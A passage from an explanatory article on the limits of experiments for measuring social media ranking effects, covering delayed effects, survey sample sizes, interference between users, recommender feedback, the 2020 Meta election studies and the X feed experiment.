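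For a result to change sign, a ranking change must have an immediate effect and a slower one in the opposite direction. A fading effect alone doesn't explain it. The next table shows an invented case in which a ranking change immediately raises daily use by 1% but also gradually drives people away, and this slower effect eventually lowers daily use by 2%. The table assumes that half of the slow effect appears within a month, and half of what remains within each following month. Participants in the 2026 workshop gave a similar half-life, about a month, for the effect of ranking changes on daily active users.

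| Time since the change | Immediate effect | Slow effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | +1.00% | −0.55% | +0.45% |
| 1 month | +1.00% | −1.00% | 0 |
| 3 months | +1.00% | −1.75% | −0.75% |
| 1 year | +1.00% | −2.00% | −1.00% |

The team would probably launch this change at two weeks. By then, only about 28% of the slow effect has appeared.

Learned distrust could produce this pattern. In Cunningham's headline model, readers eventually learn to discount headlines that sound too intriguing. People who have just started to see more clickbait haven't learned this yet, so their clicks rise before their trust falls. But the published accounts of Facebook's result don't isolate the cause, and Facebook's other systems also changed over those two years.

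Microsoft's search engine Bing provides clearer evidence because its researchers deliberately made the results less relevant. Users had to reword their searches more often to complete the same task, which raised the number of searches per visit and would have looked like a gain on that metric. But they gradually lost confidence in the search engine and came back less often.

Habit is a likely explanation for the notification results. A notification can bring someone back today, but a person who receives too many may learn to swipe them away unread or turn them off, and the platform then loses a way to reach them. Sigerson and colleagues list several causes that have little to do with learning, such as the time of year, visits that would have happened later without the change, and a system running out of its best items.

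A short test can also miss occasional users, whose response may matter most. Someone who opens an app every day is almost certain to enter a one-week test, while someone who visits once a month probably won't. If frequent users enjoy a change and occasional users dislike it, the early result will be too favourable.

### How Google measured what users learn

Running a test for longer doesn't reveal how much users have learned. Suppose a search engine shows one group of users more ads than another, and that group immediately clicks on 30% more ads. Over the next three months, they learn to ignore ads, which lowers their clicks by 3%. The gap between the groups would narrow slightly, but a holiday season or an unrelated software update could easily change it by as much.

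*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the two effects. After the main test ended, Google showed both groups the same search page again, so any remaining difference between them had to come from what they had experienced before. In the example above, the people who had seen extra advertisements would now click on 3% fewer advertisements.

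This method gives no answer until the test is over, so the researchers added a second comparison. Each day, they drew a fresh random group from people who normally saw the ordinary page and gave them the new version for that day. They then compared these newcomers with people who had been seeing the new version for weeks. Both groups saw the same kind of page on the same day, so the gap between them showed how much the long-term group had learned so far. (Google followed browser cookies rather than named people, so a person who cleared their cookies would look like someone new.)

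The researchers tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. Each time, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, much like the curve in the table. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper summarised in the team's account, found that users were learning from the quality of past advertisements. They became less inclined to click after seeing advertisements that were irrelevant or led to poor pages, and more inclined after seeing good ones.

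Because of these findings, Google revised its ad auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing an ad, and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Google says the cut was good for both users and the business. Ordinary tests might have favoured more ads, because extra ads bring in money immediately. The music service Pandora found that learning can take even longer. In its multi-year ad experiment, some effects after one year were more than double those at two months.

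Google's method would be harder to use on a personalised feed. When both groups return to the normal ranking, the models still have different records of what each group clicked, so the groups' feeds would continue to differ. The remaining gap between the groups would reflect both what users had learned and what the recommender system had learned about them.

Long tests also have drawbacks. Each of Google's studies took about three months, so the researchers had very few results from which to build a model. Engineers have to maintain an old version of the product during the test, and the people who use it may be missing an improvement. Tests can also expose users to harmful material. Meta says it exempts a small amount of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement so it can measure what its safety work achieves. Companies therefore try to predict slow outcomes from early data, but they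 still need some long experiments to check the predictions.

### How many answers a survey needs

Waiting doesn't help if the outcome is too noisy to measure. People's well-being varies for many reasons, such as their health, work and sleep, and a change to a feed may make only a small difference. A test has to detect that difference by comparing the average answers of two random groups.

The number of answers it needs depends on the size of the effect, d, measured in standard deviations of the survey answers. If each group gives n answers, chance alone makes the difference between their averages vary with a standard error of √(2/n). Two common conventions then determine the sample size:

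- A difference counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
- For an 80% chance of passing that threshold (80% "power"), the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in total.

Setting d equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

n = 15.7 / d²

Because the formula squares the effect, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many answers. The table shows three cases. Its last column assumes that 2% of users respond when asked.

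| True effect, in standard deviations | Answers needed per group | Users to ask per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 390 | about 20,000 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 | about 314,000 |
| 0.01 | about 157,000 | about 7.9 million |

On a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a point. The average would change by that much if one person in ten moved a full point in the same direction and nobody else changed.

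Platforms record engagement for every user, but they measure satisfaction through surveys that only some users answer. With a million users in each group, a test can reliably detect a change in engagement of 0.004 standard deviations. If 2% of those users answer a survey, the smallest change in satisfaction the test can reliably detect is 0.028 standard deviations, seven times as large. The people deciding whether to launch a change could therefore see a clear gain in engagement and "no significant change" in satisfaction, even if satisfaction fell by more standard deviations than engagement rose.

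Noise is a bigger problem when an effect builds slowly. If only 28% of the effect has appeared after two weeks, a survey at that point needs about 13 times as many answers to detect it as it would once the full effect is present. Platforms can reduce that number by surveying the same people before and after a change. If the earlier answers have a correlation of 0.6 with the later ones, adjusting for them reduces the number needed by 36%, but then people have to answer twice.

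The formula also assumes that the people who answer the survey are like those who don't. If unhappy users close it without responding, for example, a larger sample won't fix the resulting bias.

### What platforms found when they asked

Platforms have had most success with survey questions about specific experiences. If a platform changes how strongly its ranking penalises nudity, the share of users who report seeing nudity can change too. Meta regularly surveyed people on Facebook and Instagram about whether they had encountered problems such as bullying, misinformation or impersonation in the past seven days. In 2020, Instagram compared its users with a holdout group that hadn't received recent product changes. The changes had not made reports of bullying less common, but users who received them described the bullying as less severe.

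These surveys can also find problems that automated detection misses. A classifier might not flag a message that the recipient experiences as harassment because of who sent it. At the workshop that led to Cunningham and colleagues' paper, one platform summed up its experience as "a narrow scope works". Platforms can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, for example, but raising teenagers' general well-being is much harder.

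Users' satisfaction with a platform rarely changes enough to measure. Two platforms at the workshop used satisfaction surveys to judge product changes, and participants agreed that most ranking changes had too small an effect to detect reliably. Facebook also asked users whether the company cared about them. Even large product changes generally had no significant effect on the answers, and a 2020 internal document described such measures as often too noisy to guide everyday product decisions.

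Well-being, political polarisation and other broad outcomes are even less sensitive to ranking changes, which typically move them by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018, for instance, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change and found no difference in general well-being.

A change can improve a specific experience without measurably changing a broader outcome. In an Instagram test, hiding the number of likes on posts reduced reports of negative social comparison (people feeling worse about themselves after comparing themselves with others) by 2% but had no measurable effect on well-being.

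A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose that 20% of users normally report negative comparison, and that hiding likes prevents 2% of these cases. Hiding likes would then help 0.4% of all users. If each of them gains half a standard deviation in well-being, which would be a large improvement, the average across all users rises by 0.002 standard deviations. Detecting this would take about 3.9 million answers per group. Apart from the 2%, the numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that Instagram could have found the same null result even if hiding likes made a real difference to the people it helped.

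### Effects that fall on a few users

The same dilution can hide harm. Suppose a new ranking lowers well-being by 0.2 standard deviations among 5% of users and does nothing to the other 95%. The average effect is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 standard deviations, so a survey of all users would need about 157,000 answers per group to detect it, compared with about 390 per group for a survey of only the affected users.

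If an effect falls on a share s of users, surveying everyone takes 1/s² times as many answers as surveying only those users, which here means 400 times as many. Even a general survey could find the effect with far fewer answers if it recorded who belonged to the subgroup. Around 7,900 answers from each group would include about 390 from affected users, which the researchers could analyse separately.

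Identifying the affected users is hard. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be harmless for most people but not for someone with an eating disorder. A platform doesn't usually know who has one, and trying to find out would raise serious privacy concerns. Age, country and frequency of use are easier to record, but they may be poor guides to who is vulnerable.

Searching for the subgroup after the test can also produce false positives. If researchers check 20 unrelated subgroups in which nothing has changed, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect at the 5% level. A stricter threshold reduces this risk, but the test then needs about 750 answers from each subgroup instead of 390. It is safer to use complaints, interviews or clinical research to name the likely subgroups before the test begins.

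Platforms disagree about how often ranking changes affect groups of users differently. Several workshop participants said they often saw large differences between countries, age groups, and heavy and light users, while others thought most changes had a similar proportional effect on everyone. Even a similar proportional effect can matter more for some people. A 10% increase in violent videos adds one a month for someone who usually sees ten and 100 for someone who sees 1,000.

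A platform can sometimes avoid the survey problem by measuring exposure directly. In a 2021 study, a team changed YouTube's recommender to reduce the amount of "unhealthy" content watched by the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than by the average user. Viewing logs make that group easy to find, but they don't show whether its members were worse off before the change or better off after it.

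### What a null result can rule out

When a test finds no significant effect, the most useful result is the range of effects that still fit the data. If a survey has 6,300 answers per group and the two averages are equal, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.035 to +0.035 standard deviations. A harmful effect of 0.05 on the average user is then unlikely, but one of 0.03 still fits the data. Serious harm to a minority fits too, because a drop of 0.7 standard deviations among 5% of users would lower the average by only 0.035.

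Small effects can also accumulate. If 20 ranking changes each lower well-being by 0.01 and the effects add up, the total is 0.2. Each of the 20 tests would be unlikely to detect the effect of its own change, but comparing users who received all the changes with a holdout group that received none could detect the total with about 390 answers from each group.

None of this is evidence of harm. The same interval is equally consistent with a benefit of 0.03, and a ranking change could just as easily help 5% of users as hurt them. Twenty small effects may differ in direction and cancel out. The data support a critic's claim that there must be undetected harm no more than they support a company's claim that its feed is safe.

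Even a significant result can mislead if the survey is too small. Suppose the true effect is a harm of 0.01, and a platform again collects 6,300 answers per group. It has about a 9% chance of getting a significant result, which would require an estimate of at least 0.035, three and a half times the true effect. About one in 15 of these significant results would wrongly show a benefit. If companies or journalists publicise only the significant results, readers will see effects that are too large and sometimes in the wrong direction.

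Even a long experiment can leave uncertainty about how a platform affects its users. Facebook has withheld advertisements from a random 0.5% of its users since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 53,000 users and found no statistically significant difference in how much those with and without advertisements valued Facebook. Nine years is long enough for people to learn to ignore advertisements or tire of them, so this is much stronger evidence than a two-week test would provide. But the survey measured how much people valued access to Facebook, which isn't the same as their well-being, and an average can't rule out a larger effect on a few of them.

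To show that a change is harmless, a company has to decide in advance how much harm would matter, then collect enough answers to rule out that much harm. If it chooses 0.01 standard deviations, it needs about 77,000 answers per group, even if the two groups' averages are equal. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations on one user in twenty would still be at the limit of what the data could rule out, because it averages 0.01 across all users.

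## Why experiments on individual users miss effects on everyone

An A/B test measures what happens to users whose feeds change while almost everyone else's stay the same. More answers and longer tests make that measurement more precise, but they don't measure what happens when everyone's feed changes. A company about to launch a change needs to know that, and so does a government that wants to know how ranking has affected politics.

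A social media feed consists of what other people post and share, and the models that rank it learn from everybody's behaviour, so changing the ranking for everyone can affect a user differently from changing it for that user alone. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue that experiments on individuals therefore tend to underestimate what platforms do to whole societies, though the paper gives no estimate of how much.

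### When one user's treatment reaches another

The clearest measured case is an experiment with 61 million Facebook users, described in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012). On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed users a message encouraging them to vote. About 60,000 more people voted because they saw the message. The researchers also compared friends of people who had received the message with friends of people who hadn't, and estimated that another 280,000 people voted because their friends had received it.

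An ordinary A/B test would have found only the 60,000. To see why, suppose that seeing the message raises someone's chance of voting by a, and that having all their friends see it adds a further b. If a test treats a random half of users, people in both groups have about half of their friends treated, so both groups gain b/2. The friends' influence cancels out of the comparison:

(a + b/2) − b/2 = a

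Showing the message to everyone would raise turnout by a + b. The experiment does not measure b, which comes from interference, where one user's treatment affects other users' outcomes.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and matched 15 million users to public voting records. The message raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. Each close friend assigned to see it added about 0.10 points. People had about five close friends on average, so the effect through friends was about twice the direct effect, or roughly 180,000 extra votes compared with 90,000.

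To check that the friend effect wasn't a coincidence, the researchers kept the friendship network fixed and randomly reshuffled who was counted as having seen the message 1,000 times. In 99% of the reshuffles, the result fell between −0.09 and 0.07 points, below the observed 0.10. The totals are less certain, because the researchers extrapolated them from the 13 states with usable records.

Interference also weakens experiments on ranking. If a platform gives one user a chronological feed, she still sees posts that her friends found through the ranking algorithm and then shared, so ranking continues to influence what is in her feed.

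Interference can also make an effect look too large. Suppose a platform tests a feature that moves treated users' posts higher in their friends' feeds. Treated users get 110 replies each instead of 100, but the extra replies come from people who would otherwise have replied to the untreated users, so those users get only 90. The test compares 110 with 90 and shows a gain of 22%. If the platform gives the feature to everyone, all the posts compete on equal terms again and the gain disappears.

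### Creators respond to launches, not to tests

People who post for a living watch what gets them an audience, but they would hardly notice the effect of a small test. Imagine a cooking channel that makes only step-by-step lessons and gets 100,000 views a week, and a new ranking that would double the views of those lessons. If the platform tests the ranking on 1% of users, those users' 1,000 views become 2,000, and the channel's total rises by 1%, which is well within normal weekly variation. After a full launch, the total would be 200,000, and rival channels would start making lessons too.

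A long holdout doesn't solve this problem, because when creators change what they make, users in the holdout get the changed videos too. The platform is then comparing two ways of ranking the same altered supply. The difference between the groups doesn't include the effect of the change in supply, which may affect users more than the change in ranking does.

This adaptation could improve a feed or make it worse. In Cunningham's model of headlines, dishonest publishers invent intriguing stories because clicks bring them readers. A test that stopped rewarding clicks for a few users would leave that incentive in place, so it would underestimate the benefit of stopping for everyone. Similarly, a test that rewarded angry replies for a few users would underestimate the harm of rewarding them for everyone.

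Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider creators' incentives an important way for platforms to affect what people see. For example, they say a platform that stops paying for one type of content will probably get less of it. This expectation is reasonable but hasn't been measured, and there are few good public measurements of how creators respond to ranking changes.

### Recommenders that learn from the experiment

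A recommender system also adapts, because its models train on how users responded to its previous recommendations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe this loop on YouTube, where the system infers a viewer's tastes from their behaviour, its recommendations shift those tastes, and the system updates on the changed behaviour. A change that lasts a week can therefore influence the feed long after the platform has removed it.

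*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which this seems to have happened. One of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, wanted to discourage late-night viewing, so it asked 28 celebrities to record videos, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep.

From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos for a random 10% of its users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. Each user's boost ended once one reminder appeared in their feed, a tiny change for people who typically receive about 400 videos a day. The analysis compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others.

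The campaign backfired. During that week, the treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time on it overall. The increase then outlasted the campaign:

| Period | Late-night use, compared with control | Total use, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +14.75% | +2.18% |
| Following weeks | +3.6% to +6.9%, through week 8 | +0.8% to +1.0%, through week 6 |

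The mix of videos changed too. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of treated users' recommendations than of the control group's, and anime a 2.5% larger share. The share of videos about books fell by 2.4%, and the share about cars by 1.8%. A category generally gained more if people who liked celebrity videos had also tended to receive it before the experiment.

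Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The boost showed those users more of the videos, they responded, and the models updated their predictions of what those users wanted. On this account, the campaign gave the recommender new training data that made it better at keeping people awake.

The researchers didn't observe the models retraining, so this explanation rests on the pattern of results. In its favor, time spent on live streams, which the boosted ranking didn't affect, stayed the same, so users hadn't simply grown fonder of the app. But the change in the mix has another possible explanation. People who stay up later see more of whatever the system recommends at night, which could raise the share of games and anime even if the models' predictions about these users hadn't changed. The effect is also surprisingly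 large for one short clip. If it came entirely from the users who received a reminder because of the boost, their late-night use rose by 93% that week.

Treated and control users also shared the same models. What the system learned from the treated 10% could have changed recommendations for everyone else, which would make the measured difference too small. In most tests of a new ranking, control users also influence the treatment. While only 1% of users have the new ranking, its models may learn mainly from how the other 99% behave under the old one. After launch, the old ranking no longer produces new data.

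### The 2020 election experiments

The best-known experiments on ranking and politics randomised individuals. Academics and Meta researchers ran them together on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta did not pay them and could not block publication.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the normal ranked feeds to chronological ones for three months. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and politically mixed sources. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

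Another experiment tested the idea that Facebook puts people in echo chambers. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 users. For the treated half, Facebook lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, pages and groups that it predicted shared the user's politics, including nonpolitical posts.

| Share of what users saw | Control | Treated |
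|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources from the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil content | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Sources that repeatedly posted misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

Time spent on Facebook barely changed. Treated users engaged less with like-minded posts overall because they saw fewer of them, but they were more likely to engage with each one they saw. Between six and thirteen weeks after the change began, the researchers surveyed users on eight outcomes, including affective polarisation (how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other), extreme views and belief in false claims. None changed measurably, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

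A third experiment removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a group drawn from 23,000 Facebook users for three months. It too found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023), where Guess teaches. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, published by Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues in July 2026, reports a larger cut in exposure. The researchers reduced what users saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% on both platforms. They found no measurable effects, even among people who had already seen a lot of content from those sources.

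Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that these studies changed individual feeds and then drew conclusions about society. The experiment on like-minded sources could only reorder posts that a user's friends, pages and groups had shared. Most of those friends still had the normal ranking, which influenced what they saw and shared. The treated users also lived among people whose feeds hadn't changed, so if polarisation spreads through conversation, talking to those people could still have polarised them.

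### Emergency measures during the study

The normal feed, used as the comparison for these experiments, was changing. After the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

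Guess and colleagues found that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Some of that difference may have come from emergency measures that Meta later withdrew, so the result may not show how well Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation.

If the measures cut the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by the full 24% for the whole experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed's advantage would have been smaller without them. The ranked feed had 59.1% as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed, so without the measures it would have had about 78% as much (59.1/0.76). That is 22% less than the chronological feed, rather than 41% less. This estimate is rough, and the true correction could be smaller because the measures covered only part of the three months. Bagchi and colleagues also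 define untrustworthy sources differently, and they note that a possible surge in false claims around the election might increase the drop they estimated.

Guess and colleagues had partly anticipated the criticism, acknowledging in their paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system. The journal *Science* nevertheless published an editorial alongside the critics' letter. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, the editors wanted to add a more prominent caveat to the paper's conclusions.

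Despite the emergency measures, the randomised experiment is still a valid comparison of chronological feeds with the ranked feeds Facebook was using at the time. It can't show how a chronological feed would have compared with the ranking Facebook used in an ordinary month. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, but Meta didn't have to register its changes, and the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of them.

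### Why switching a ranking off may not undo it

All of these experiments took something away from people who had used the platforms for years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the language app Duolingo as an example of why this is a problem. If researchers asked long-time users to stop for a week, the users would still speak their new language almost as well as before, but it would be wrong to conclude that the lessons had taught them nothing. An effect that doesn't reverse when its cause is removed is called hysteresis.

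Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, because an increase would have raised ethical concerns. They warned that an increase might polarise people more than a reduction depolarises them.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent experiment that tested switching users to and from a ranked feed. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and before the study 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

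| Outcome, in standard deviations | Switching the ranking on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All political attitudes combined (higher = more conservative) | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |

Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. If the effect were reversible, switching the ranking off should have moved attitudes by about −0.12, but the estimate was slightly positive and close to zero. Turning the ranking on or off had no significant effect on party loyalty or affective polarisation, which matches the findings at Meta.

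The accounts people followed may explain this. X's ranking showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed and far fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. The researchers reconstructed what these people's chronological feeds would have shown at the end of the study, and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who then turned the ranking off would keep seeing posts from those accounts. Among people who had used the ranked feed all along, switching it off didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

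That mechanism would help explain the null results at Meta, but the evidence for it is incomplete because nobody in the study switched the ranking on and then off again. The two columns of the table describe different people, who had chosen different feeds before the study began. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't remove the difference, but people who seek out a chronological feed may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as reacting more strongly to a ranked one.

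The result is also specific to one platform at one time. X's ranking favoured conservative posts in 2023, and the shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents. A platform whose ranking promoted both sides equally might not change average opinion.

### Randomising whole groups of connected users

Researchers can reduce interference by randomising groups instead of individuals. In graph cluster randomisation, they divide the network into clusters of people who interact mostly with each other, and give everyone in a cluster the same version of the feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that platforms have long used this method in their own product tests, although the 2020 election studies did not.

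The earlier formula shows what it gains. Let q be the share of a user's friends who are in the same cluster, and suppose the platform treats half of the clusters. A treated user now has all the friends inside the cluster treated and half of those outside it, while a control user has only half of those outside. The difference between the groups becomes:

a + qb

With the ratio from the 2012 voting experiment, a is 1 and b is 2, so the full effect is 3. A test on individuals would measure 1. If clusters contained 80% of people's friends, the cluster test would measure 2.6.

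The cost is precision. People in the same cluster resemble each other, so a second answer from a cluster adds less information than an answer from somewhere new. If each cluster provides m answers, and c is the correlation between the answers of two people in the same cluster, the number of answers needed rises by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)c

The table applies this factor, with a correlation of only 0.01, to the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. That sample is about 6,300 answers per group when researchers randomise individuals.

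| Answers per cluster | Answers needed per group | Clusters needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6,300 | about 6,300 |
| 100 | about 12,500 | about 125 |
| 1,000 | about 69,000 | about 69 |
| 100,000 | about 6.3 million | about 63 |

The experiment needs at least about 63 clusters per group, however many people answer in each cluster. To detect an effect of 0.01, it would need at least about 1,570 per group, or 3,140 in total. Larger clusters contain more of their members' friendships, but there are fewer of them to compare. A platform could find thousands of separate friendship groups, but there are too few countries to use as clusters for an effect that small.

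Even perfect clusters of friends would miss effects that spread through creators, whose audiences may span every cluster, or through models that all clusters may share. On platforms like TikTok, where feeds are mostly strangers' videos, friends account for little of what a user sees, so researchers would have to define clusters in some other way, for example by language or shared audiences.

Some studies partly avoid this problem by randomising existing groups instead of individuals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a field experiment that randomised Reddit communities, others that randomised municipalities, and a trial of teenagers' social media use that assigns whole groups. These designs can detect norms and habits that spread within a community. But an effect on national politics might spread through journalists, candidates and election results, which everyone in the country shares. That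 would leave no unaffected group in the country for comparison.

For effects on that scale, Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend combining experiments with other evidence, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. Researchers have used Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges to estimate its effect on students' mental health. Their estimates could be wrong if students at the colleges that got Facebook first already differed from students elsewhere. But A/B tests rely on different assumptions, so if both methods show an effect in the same direction, a shared error is less likely.

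### What the null results still rule out

The Meta experiments are still informative. They changed feeds in four ways, sometimes drastically, and none of the changes measurably altered people's political attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight outcomes. They also estimated 272 effects within subgroups, such as people with strong views or little digital literacy, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

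A few weeks of seeing mostly like-minded posts on Facebook therefore probably doesn't make the average user much more partisan, at least in a heated election season among people who had used the site for years. This is plausible because political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, and people also get political information from television, friends and many other places. Even deliberate persuasion is difficult.

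Critics who believe that ranking has had a large effect on politics now have to argue that most of it came through years of accumulated exposure, influence between users, or what creators and politicians choose to post. Each explanation is reasonable but needs its own evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect the flaws in experiments on individuals to usually bias results towards zero, but they accept that some feedback weakens an effect as it spreads, or even reverses it.

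The total effect depends heavily on the strength of that feedback. In the voting experiments, it was almost six times the direct effect in 2010 and three times in 2012. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations on individuals would be small enough to fit the findings of Nyhan and colleagues. Multiplying it by three would give 0.3, and multiplying it by six would give 0.6, which would be a large change in a country's politics. But nobody has measured the multiplier for polarisation, and the effects that Nyhan and colleagues estimated were much smaller than 0.1. Even multiplied by six, most of them would be less than 0.2.

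For some decisions, the individual effect is the right one to measure. Someone considering giving up social media for a month would do so while everyone else stays on it, as would a participant in an experiment that pays individuals to stop. But a school deciding whether to ask all its pupils to stop together needs evidence from an experiment that randomises schools.

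## Why employees cannot trace outcomes to causes, and why companies may not look

A platform's staff often don't know what its ranking does to people, even though they can read the code, the logs and the results of every experiment. So many parts of the system change at once that nobody can tell which of them produced a given result. Companies also have reasons not to find out, since an unwelcome answer can cause a team to miss its targets or end up as evidence in a lawsuit. Better statistics can help a company trace these effects, but they won't make it willing to look for them.

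### Hundreds of weights

Cunningham and colleagues write that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds more terms than a three-weight scoring formula, or has weights that change with the context. Companies want to know which weights would keep the most users coming back in the long run, but practitioners have not agreed on a method for finding them.

Suppose a formula has 200 weights. A platform could raise or lower each one slightly, at random and independently for every user. A single experiment could then estimate whether a small increase in each weight helps or hurts, because the effects of the other 199 would average out.

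That shows which way to move each weight but not how far. To find the best setting, the platform also has to know how quickly the benefit of changing each weight tapers off, which adds 200 quantities to estimate. It has to know how the weights affect each other too, because a high weight on comments might be harmless alongside a heavy penalty for reported posts and damaging without one. There are 19,900 pairs among 200 weights, and even if none of them interacted, about 1,000 would look significant at the 5% level.

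The effects are also tiny. According to TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* (2026), Meta told investors that its largest update yet to how it ranks Reels, its short videos, had raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. If the standard deviation of sessions per user is about as large as the average (an assumption for illustration), the effect size d is 0.0015 standard deviations. By the formula n = 15.7/d², a test would need about 7 million users in each group to detect it reliably. Changing one weight among hundreds will usually have a smaller effect than replacing a whole model, and detecting an effect half as large would take about 28 million users in each group.

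Other teams also keep launching changes while a platform waits for retention to change, so the best weights for the spring ranker may not be best for the autumn one. Cunningham and colleagues explain that, in practice, platforms can try only a small fraction of the possible weightings.

### Precise estimates of the wrong quantity

Platforms could instead use their logs, which record how often billions of people comment, share and return, and how much they watch. Estimates from logs are more precise than those from experiments because logs contain so much more data, but they are also biased.

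| Users | Comments per week | Days of use per week |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 10 | 6 |
| Quiet | 2 | 3 |

An analyst who draws a line through these two groups will find that each extra comment is associated with 0.375 extra days of use (three days divided by eight comments). But suppose the sociable users come back because their friends are on the platform, and commenting has no effect on whether anyone returns. If the company raises the weight on comments until everyone writes one more per week, it will gain no extra days of use. Data from another billion users would narrow the margin of error around 0.375 but would not move the estimate closer to the true effect, which is zero.

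The analyst can do better by comparing each user with herself in different weeks, which removes constant differences between people but not differences between occasions. On the night of a cup final, for example, the match leads a football fan both to comment more and to open the app more often. Cunningham and colleagues consider bias from unrecorded differences between users and between sessions difficult to remove convincingly.

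Dividing work among teams can make it even harder to trace outcomes to causes. In written answers to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Meta (2023) responded to a press report that Facebook had no team devoted to how its ranking affects the spread of misinformation. It said the work "is not centralized within one team" and described how its integrity, policy and engineering staff shared it. This arrangement may leave nobody responsible for explaining the combined effect of all the teams' changes, even though it is a sensible way to find and remove false posts.

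### A fault that took Facebook months to find

Staff can struggle to trace even a plain malfunction. In March 2022, Alex Heath of The Verge reported on an internal Facebook document about what its engineers called a "massive ranking failure". The engineers had noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed the previous October. Facebook was supposed to lower the ranking of posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged, but it was distributing those posts more widely instead, and their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide.

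The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the problem on 11 March 2022. The fault dated from 2019 but caused no noticeable trouble until October 2021, so a search through the changes made that autumn would have missed it.

Experiments are little help with a fault like this, because nobody launches a bug deliberately, and if it affects everyone there is no unaffected group to compare with. Engineers have to work backwards from a symptom, and in this case the symptom kept disappearing.

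The failure had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks", according to an estimate in the internal document. Meta confirmed the incident, but a spokesman said that the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, that these coincided with small, temporary increases in its internal metrics, and that the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on those metrics. The two accounts are compatible, because the estimate covered views exposed to the risk, and most of those would have been of harmless posts anyway.

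### Twitter's unexplained political tilt

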